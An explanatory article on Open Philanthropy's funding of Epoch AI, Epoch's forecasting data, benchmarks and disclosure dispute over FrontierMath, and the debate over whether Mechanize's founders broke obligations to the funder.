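# Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch AI and the 2025 Mechanize controversy

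## What is Epoch AI, and why did Open Philanthropy fund it in 2022?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that collects data on AI models, tests their capabilities and forecasts AI progress. Its main funder since June 2022 has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In April 2025 three Epoch staff members, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Open Philanthropy had supported Epoch through its programme on the risks of advanced AI, and many people who work on those risks think faster AI progress increases them. People then argued over whether the founders, Epoch or Open Philanthropy had done wrong. Much of the argument took place on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

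Part of the argument is about what Open Philanthropy meant to fund in 2022. It published very little about this at the time, so most of the evidence comes from what its staff wrote before and after.

### Open Philanthropy and its programme on AI

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. Most of the money still came from Tuna and Moskovitz, and by late 2025 the organisation had helped them give away more than $4 billion, as Coefficient Giving (2025) reported. Its staff look for grants and recommend them to a donor, usually Good Ventures, which pays for them, so it uses the word "recommending" when it announces a grant.

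The organisation chooses causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much other donors already give, and how much difference more money could make. Within a cause, it looks for the most expected benefit per dollar. Staff can sometimes measure progress directly, as with the amount of lead in people's blood. They have no comparable measure for a fall in the probability of a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving explained that in that area staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another.

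Open Philanthropy's AI programme dates from 2015. In 2016, staff estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the organisation expected mostly good outcomes but worried about the worst ones, which companies had weak commercial reasons to prevent. The field was so new that few useful interventions were obvious, so Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and training, and deliberately supported people who disagreed about what the risks were.

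Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it was directing more than $200 million a year from donors other than Good Ventures. It explained in *The story behind our new name* that many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organisation.

### How Epoch began

Epoch grew out of a spreadsheet of data on machine learning models. Jaime Sevilla, later its director, was a PhD student frustrated that people discussed AI progress with so few numbers. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla described going through about a hundred important machine learning papers with Pablo Villalobos and recording each model's size and the resources used to train it. *Parameter counts in Machine Learning* (Sevilla, 2021) presented an early result, a public dataset of model sizes with 139 data points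 going back to the 1950s. Other volunteers joined during 2021.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper from early 2022, made the group well known. It tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is convenient because it applies to very different kinds of models and because outsiders can often estimate it from details such as the hardware and the length of the training run. The group assembled figures for more than 100 models and released the data with an interactive chart. *The Economist*, the OECD and the website Our World in Data featured the work.

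*Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 June 2022. The version on Epoch AI's own site names seven founders: Sevilla as director, Besiroglu as associate director, and Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Erdil and Barnett were not among them. Besiroglu, who left in 2025 to start Mechanize, had previously done research at MIT, led strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

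Epoch was not yet legally independent. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own, so the first grant presumably passed through Rethink Priorities. Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher who was forecasting AI progress, was one of Epoch's two outside advisers.

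The founders planned to gather and extrapolate data on trends in machine learning, and to build quantitative models of when advanced AI might arrive. They described when and how it would arrive as core questions for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. They also wanted to build a field of AI forecasting, and saw releasing their data as part of that. The announcement did not promise to slow AI development or to keep results from AI companies. The founders pointed to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, only in a footnote. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), published three years after the grant, states a policy of neutrality on whether AI progress is good.

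### The grant of June 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,960,000 for Epoch in June 2022, the month Epoch launched. The money was for general support, so Epoch could spend it on any of its work. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its own list of donations, shows the same amount and date.

Open Philanthropy's published explanation, *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022), is three sentences long. It gives the amount and type of grant, describes Epoch as an organisation that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts "the development of transformative artificial intelligence", and places the grant within the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy did not estimate the expected benefit, state the grant's duration or explain how forecasting would make anyone safer. It also published no conditions about slowing AI, who could use Epoch's findings or what Epoch's staff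 might do after leaving, though a private grant agreement could have contained further terms.

Entries this short were normal. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) is just as brief. It records a grant of $364,893, made in the same month, to AI Impacts, a research group that works on strategic questions about advanced AI. AI Impacts had been a grantee since at least November 2020, yet Epoch, a new grantee, received $1.96 million, more than five times as much. Epoch was then advertising for two to four full-time staff at $60,000 to $80,000 a year. At the top of that range, its grant equals more than 24 years of one person's salary, before taxes and overheads. Whatever its reasons, Open Philanthropy was paying for a staffed organisation, since a single study would have cost far less.

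### Why a funder worried about AI would pay for trend data

The best guide to Open Philanthropy's thinking before the grant is a 2020 essay, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, by Luke Muehlhauser, the head of its AI governance work. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a given goal would help or harm. Tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. Speeding up AI might improve politics through faster economic growth, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards. This matters for the later dispute because Open Philanthropy had said publicly, two years before the grant, that it did not know whether faster AI progress was bad.

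Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" and gave a small example of how the funder calculates expected value. In it, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. The next calculation is not Open Philanthropy's own, but it illustrates the problem. If the grant instead had a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value would fall to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit would cost $50,000. Research that reliably revealed the harmful cases in advance would let the funder avoid them and recover the lost 20 units, so a funder in this position might pay for research before advocacy. Muehlhauser listed research on how AI may develop over time among the programme's priorities.

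In a November 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser applied much the same reasoning to Epoch by name (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He wrote that Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risk from AI was, when the worst dangers might arrive and what would reduce them. He said most of its AI funding had therefore gone to developing talent and to "basic knowledge production" and scientific investigation, and he gave Epoch as the example of knowledge production. This is the most direct explanation anyone at the funder gave. It came more than two years after the grant, though it fits what Muehlhauser had written in 2020.

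In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined such AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her report estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected when someone could afford that much, given better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets. A record of past training runs is relevant to this projection because it shows how fast the amount of computation has been growing.

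Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In August 2022, two months after the Epoch grant, Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that Cotra had moved the median ten years closer.

Davidson took the approach further and asked how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, worked with "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation:

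effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson guessed that automating every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times (four factors of ten) as much effective compute as automating a fifth of them. If human investment alone adds about half a factor of ten each year, closing that gap takes eight years. A fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research and economic growth, shortened this to about five years, and the median across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs was about three.

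Historical data affects the answer a good deal. Most measurements in particular areas of AI suggested that algorithms were doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson cautiously assumed two and a half. He noted that a faster rate would bring forward the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work by two to five years. Better trend data could narrow that range. It could help less with the input Davidson ranked as most important, the total computation that such an AI would need, because no record of past models can measure it directly. When Davidson lowered the median guess for that number by a factor of 100,000, the median arrival date moved from 2043 to about 2034.

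Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the group coded Davidson's model and ran the simulations. Davidson also thanked Besiroglu and Erdil, who later co-founded Mechanize, for comments. An engineer on the project recalled, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the following year improving it. So when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Epoch, its own researchers were already building the kind of forecasts that Epoch proposed to support. This probably counted in Epoch's favour, although Open Philanthropy did not say so. Its further grant of $188,558 in February 2023, for Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI, strengthens that inference.

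Epoch's researchers planned to use trends in their data to choose the inputs for their forecasting models. In July 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues found in *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* that the size of notable models had been growing ten times faster since 2018 than before, and presented this as relevant to forecasting what AI would be able to do.

A forecast is useful to a grantmaker only if it changes a decision. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a funder can pay for doctoral students and wait for them to become professors. Most of that money would arrive too late if it is five years away, and safeguards that companies or governments can adopt quickly would look better. Forecasts matter for policy too. If a law applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute, the number of developers it affects depends on how fast compute grows.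 Epoch later gave this as an example of a question it could answer without recommending a policy.

Open Philanthropy's staff connected forecasts with grants in general terms. Schukraft (2023) described an essay contest seeking arguments that could change the organisation's views on AI timelines and catastrophic risk, and linked the contest to the worldview behind its AI grants. In a separate discussion of how the organisation compares grants across risks, Schukraft noted that the results of its rough calculations depend heavily on such assumptions, and that the organisation had no official view on timelines.

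People who dealt with Open Philanthropy disagree about how much its AI forecasts affected its grants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued that the organisation's belief in a distant arrival date, typified by Cotra's report, effectively controlled its funding. A commenter who had worked at a research centre with Open Philanthropy money agreed that the organisation's outlook around 2020 amounted to a median forecast of roughly thirty years, but thought this had made little difference to grants for technical research. The commenter's reason was that people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI arrives soon, because in that case they have more chance of changing the outcome. This is plausible for technical safety work, which is worth starting early on almost any forecast, but less so for governance, where Muehlhauser had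 written that the funder could not yet tell which goals were worth pursuing.

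## What has the funder paid for since, and how much does Epoch depend on it?

Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, has given Epoch about $47.8 million in nine grants since June 2022. That is about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch publishes. More than half the money came after April 2025, the month Mechanize was founded.

### The grants

The dates and amounts below are those that Epoch AI publishes.

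| Date | Amount | Purpose | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | $1.96 million |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI | $2.15 million |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | $9.07 million |
| April 2024 (February 2025 according to Good Ventures) | $4,132,488 | General support | $13.20 million |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark | $13.27 million |
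| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | $21.77 million |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers | $24.51 million |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget | $25.11 million |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | $47.85 million |

The funder gave $13.3 million up to March 2025, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $26.1 million after that. The October 2026 grant makes up nearly half of the total. Open Philanthropy continued to publish only brief reasons for its grants. For the April 2023 grant, it added the economic effects of advanced AI to the subjects it expected Epoch to help forecast. The small FrontierMath grant had a more specific purpose. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, which reproduces the funder's text, Epoch planned a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some of the problems.

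Epoch dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures, in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, dates it to February 2025 and describes it as lasting two years. The $4.1 million is unlikely to be part of the $8.5 million from April 2025, although Good Ventures' date is close to that month. An older version of Epoch's list, *Our Funding*, included the $4.1 million and gifts from January 2025 but not the $8.5 million, and the current list includes both. Even if the two overlapped completely, the funder's total would still be $43.7 million, or 95% of the listed donations.

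Open Philanthropy gave about 96% of the $50.1 million in donations to Epoch with published amounts. Its share up to March 2025 was about 91%, so Epoch's reliance on it has grown. Other donors gave $2.2 million. The largest were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $646,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also finances that fund, with $600,000.

These percentages cover only donations, and Epoch also has other income. Its list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supported a pilot benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch also does not publish the prices of its contracts with companies and governments, but it says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that has been true since 2022, Coefficient Giving has supplied at least roughly half of Epoch's income, and probably much more. Other donors could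 not easily replace it, since the October 2026 grant alone is about ten times what all of them together have given.

Most of the grants were for general support, so outsiders cannot match each dollar to a result. But Epoch's main outputs give a fair idea of what the money made possible.

### Estimates of training compute

Epoch's database, which began as Sevilla's spreadsheet, now covers more than 3,200 machine learning systems going back to 1950. Epoch records their training compute, size, cost and hardware, and lets anyone reuse the data for free.

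When a company keeps a model's training compute secret, one common way to estimate it is to multiply four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed for 100 days. The training run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the run lasted only 50 days, the estimate is twice too high, and errors in the other quantities multiply in the same way.

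In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI estimated that pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on some of the estimates behind figures like this, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations.

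Kaplan's remark was about public estimates in general. It may well apply to some of Epoch's, but other people publish them too. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, responded to Kaplan's figures in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) by halving a guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. Anthropic had already corrected outsiders in March 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

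The effect on Epoch's trends depends on whether the errors have grown. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right. But if the estimates were accurate in 2024 and four times too high by 2026, a measured growth rate of 4.5 times a year would really be 2.25. Kaplan's statement does not show which case is closer to the truth, and it covers only one company.

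The errors could matter more for regulation. Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed certain compute thresholds, and concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. If estimates for secretive companies are too high, these projections probably are too. A law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

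Epoch's researchers had already warned that training compute was becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Their *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argued that OpenAI had got better results from a smaller final training run by putting more effort into the later stages of training. It counted only the final run, and said that experiments probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's figures suggest the same weakening link between compute and ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, according to Radar Digital, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

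### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results instead of inputs. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In its basic form the method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

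where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. To take an invented case, let a be 0.1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model ten points more capable should score 73%. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models and benchmarks connect them.

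Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 156. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

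The agreement with METR is some evidence that the acceleration is real, though both measures rely on tasks that people chose with current models in mind. The size of the acceleration is less certain because the distance between two scores depends on the formula. A rise from 150 to 160 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 110 to 120.

High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to its *Our latest work*. That month Epoch also changed the statistics behind the index to better estimate the scores' uncertainty.

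Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the research behind the method. Epoch published the code, so outsiders can at least repeat the calculation.

### The data center tracker

The $2.74 million grant of March 2026 funded a public tracker of the very large data centers where companies train and run AI models. Epoch estimates each center's power use and computing capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements. These sources show construction before a company trains models there, so the tracker can give earlier warning than a database of finished models.

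In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data center. Epoch does not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Related work covers the chips themselves. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. They also reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Officials who enforce export controls could use findings like these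 directly, and investors could use them too.

### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, consists of original problems that usually take a specialist hours to solve, and sometimes days. The problems are unpublished, so the answers should not be in a model's training data. Epoch divides them by difficulty into Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to graduate level, and Tier 4, which is research mathematics.

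Models have improved very quickly on Tier 4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 27% on the corrected version, and the best score for any model is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Tier 4 can therefore no longer show which of the strongest models is better. Epoch has since turned to problems that nobody had solved, including questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In its official tests, each model gets one attempt at a problem, with up to 72 hours and $300. By late October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the listed problems, Epoch AI reported.

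Mathematicians reviewed every question in the original benchmark, and Epoch AI estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions. The corrected version, released the next month, addressed errors in 42% of the questions. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 questions and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

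The true error rate was about eight times the early estimate. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the official answer is wrong, so the old scores probably understated what models could do. Epoch found and published the errors itself, but more than a year after FrontierMath had become a popular measure of AI progress.

### The disclosure dispute of January 2025

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch announced in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Epoch did not disclose the partnership until December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The disclosure did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

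In January 2025, after contributors and outside researchers complained, Epoch AI explained OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, and that the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. By its account, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all of them and the solutions to all but 50, a set Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

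Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name the company publicly, but it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch later acknowledged that it told only the contributors who asked. Some mathematicians might have refused to help an AI company test its models if they had known.

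Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors. Besiroglu, who left for Mechanize three months later, apologised in an online discussion and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally.

That promise did not satisfy the critics. A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. People who had contributed to help track dangerous capabilities might then have helped speed up their development. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the gap between its scores and Epoch's has other possible explanations. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team wrote that Epoch had measured 11%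 for the smaller o3-mini model, while OpenAI had announced one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have used far more computing power or extra tools to reach the higher score.

In June 2025 Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, to offer AI companies equal access and to tell every contributor where the funding came from. Epoch AI still works with OpenAI, which it lists as a collaborator on the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's problems and on software for checking solutions to unsolved ones.

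### Clients, neutrality and AI stocks

Epoch has worked for most of the leading American AI companies. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and in 2024 it made a small pilot benchmark for Anthropic. Its other clients include the EU AI Office, the British government, an electric power research institute and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donations do not subsidise its clients. It spends any profit on its public research.

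Under its rules for this work, Epoch favours projects whose results it can publish and seeks full editorial independence over them, with exceptions mainly for sensitive government work. FrontierMath shows that editorial independence alone is not enough. Epoch was free to publish any score it measured, but readers could not judge the benchmark properly without knowing who owned it.

Epoch AI is neutral on policy as well as on AI progress, so it does not lobby or recommend policies. It says that many of its projects may advance AI, including FrontierMath and its research on how models improve with scale. It accepts such projects as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Because this criterion concerns Epoch's intentions, a project could meet it and still speed up AI considerably. A funder that wants to avoid speeding up AI capabilities therefore has to judge the likely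 effects for itself.

Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI companies, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that these shares will rise if AI advances quickly, which is when its research would matter most and it would have the most use for the money. The investments give Epoch a financial interest in an industry that it measures and in which some of its clients invest. The older version of its funding page disclosed them under the heading "Conflict of Interest". Neither version names the companies or gives the size of the holdings.

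## What did the founders of Mechanize do, and did they break an obligation?

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. Besiroglu, Mechanize's chief executive, had co-founded Epoch and served as its associate director. Erdil was a researcher there. Barnett had been a staff researcher, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, and had already left. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month, so their jobs at the nonprofit would overlap with their new company.

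### The announcement

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". To show how large the market was, they cited workers' total pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. If AI could do the same work cheaply, customers would pay far less for it than they now pay in wages, so these totals are not a sales forecast.

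The first investors were Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who invest in AI companies; Patrick Collison, who heads the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. Friedman had paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, so he knew Epoch's work before investing.

Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished its departing colleagues luck, which one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum took as a tacit endorsement. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, replied to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." According to Dyos, another X user saw the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on the most advanced models. Opinion on the forum was more divided. Some commenters doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation, and others pointed out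 that Barnett had argued on the forum for years against the usual case for AI risk.

### How simulated work could automate jobs

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises, earning a reward when it succeeds. The company does not train models itself. Dina (2026) explained in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that a software engineering environment consists of a written instruction, a working codebase and a grader. The instruction might be to fix a bug or add a feature. The model edits the code, and the grader scores the result.

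To see how a model learns from scores, suppose it tries to fix a bug ten times and succeeds twice, earning 1 point for each success and 0 for each failure. In one common training method, each score is compared with the average of 0.2, so each success counts as 0.8 above average and each failure as 0.2 below. The developer then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all ten attempts had failed, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. A useful task therefore has to be hard for the model but not impossible.

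The grader matters as much as the task, because a grader that only checks whether a program runs will also reward code that no colleague could maintain. Mechanize's essay *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025) similarly argued that unless a developer can grade every part of an engineer's job, nobody can know whether an AI could do the job alone or would merely save human engineers time. The founders expected a shortage of realistic environments to hold back AI training soon, and they wanted to remove that bottleneck.

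They planned to combine practice in these environments with recordings of people doing the work. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the intended result as a "drop-in remote worker" that can plan, delegate and correct its own mistakes. Existing environments were inadequate for this because they lacked internet access, realistic office software and other agents to work with.

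### Why the founders want faster automation

The founders expect automation to produce explosive economic growth, higher living standards and products that nobody can yet imagine. At an event in San Francisco, Besiroglu said he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Barnett made a more explicit moral argument on the forum, that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today and would not predictably cause long-term harms that outweighed them.

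Besiroglu also answered the worry about wages, as Dyos reported. He expected pay to rise in jobs that complement AI, and said that even if wages fell, people would have other income such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. But the first part applies only while some jobs still need people, and the company aims to automate all of them. The second depends on who owns property and how generous governments choose to be. One forum commenter thought that once people's labour is worthless but their land and savings are not, the powerful have less reason to trade with them and more reason to take what they have.

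### Software first, then Google

Within weeks of the launch, Mechanize narrowed its immediate focus to software engineering, where graders can check much of the work automatically. It names its customers only as "the leading AI labs".

In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The investors therefore bought only about 2% of the company. By August it had about 35 staff. It presumably relied heavily on sales to pay them, although it has not published its revenue or how much its first investors put in.

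In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. An emulator is a program that imitates another machine, here a handheld games console. The company argued that existing public tests sometimes overstated and sometimes understated how well models could program. At Epoch, the founders had also worked on measuring what AI can do, but Mechanize sells to the companies whose models it tests and trains.

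Google began talks with Mechanize that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described a plan for Google to hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology. Google wanted help with coding, where its agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The deal went through by September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed a report by Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly joined too. Guive Assadi became chief executive of Mechanize, which was expected to keep operating. The final price is unclear because 新浪网 gave only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks. That figure is more than 100 times what Open Philanthropy had given Epoch by March 2025.

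### Did grant money or Epoch's work go into Mechanize?

On the forum, a commenter accused Barnett of taking money meant for AI safety and using the results to speed up AI. Barnett denied it. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with its own funding, that none of the philanthropic money he had received supported it, and that its finances and operations did not overlap with those of his earlier work. He added that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' previous jobs "in any substantial capacity".

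Another commenter, Chris Leong, welcomed the clarification but objected to the word "meaningfully", because Mechanize could have used some of Epoch's work and still regarded the use as minor. Barnett found this unfair, since nobody had produced evidence of misuse and he had plainly denied it. He compared the treatment of the accusation to cult behaviour, then conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument worse.

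Leong was right about the wording. Barnett's statement was also about plans, and he made it when the company was new. But an ambiguous denial is not evidence of wrongdoing, and the accuser admitted not knowing which results Mechanize was using.

A LessWrong commenter made the claim again in 2026, writing that the founders had basically taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. When a reader asked for a source, the commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded Mechanize and promised to correct the comment, but still thought it very likely that the grants had supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. The commenter had found Epoch research on the effects of automating jobs, but none aimed at automating them.

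The point about salaries has some merit. Open Philanthropy supplied most of Epoch's donations, so it very probably paid much of what the founders earned there. Besiroglu and Erdil also stayed at Epoch after the announcement, and they must have done some planning before it. No public evidence shows whether they did that planning on Epoch's time or their own.

The founders certainly took ideas with them. While at Epoch, they published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation. They made the same argument in Mechanize's announcement, rejecting the view that the value lies in "geniuses in a data center". Because the essay was public, any other entrepreneur could have used the argument too. Unpublished knowledge would be different, because only insiders could profit from it.

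Some people also wondered whether Mechanize had paid Epoch for anything. According to the forum post about the launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had asked whether the company would owe Epoch money for its benchmarks. The 2026 commenter cited a post on X as implying that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch, but gave no details. A sale at a fair price would mean that Epoch had not simply given its work away. It would also be in tension with Barnett's statement if the property was important to Mechanize.

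### Did the founders owe the funder anything afterwards?

Barnett denied that accepting a salary from a grantee had bound him to the funder's views. He argued that people change jobs and minds, and that neither law nor ordinary morality requires them to serve a past donor's aims indefinitely. Even if such a duty existed, he thought it would not apply to him, because as far as he knew the grant that supported him had no condition about slowing AI down.

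Open Philanthropy's published grant descriptions support him on this, since they contain no such condition. Muehlhauser had also written in 2020 that the organisation could not tell whether faster AI progress was good or bad. Barnett's accuser first described the funders as people who wanted to slow AI. After Leong objected, the accuser changed this to people who wanted to understand trends in AI to make it safer. The revised charge is weaker, because Epoch did produce the research on trends that the funder had paid for.

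The most careful reply to Barnett came from a commenter who dropped the idea of a permanent obligation. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a limited time after they leave, partly to stop them from exploiting public office for private gain and partly because even the appearance of it damages trust. On this view, a close enough fit between the founders' old jobs and their new business would create a suspicion for them to answer, even without proof that they misused anything.

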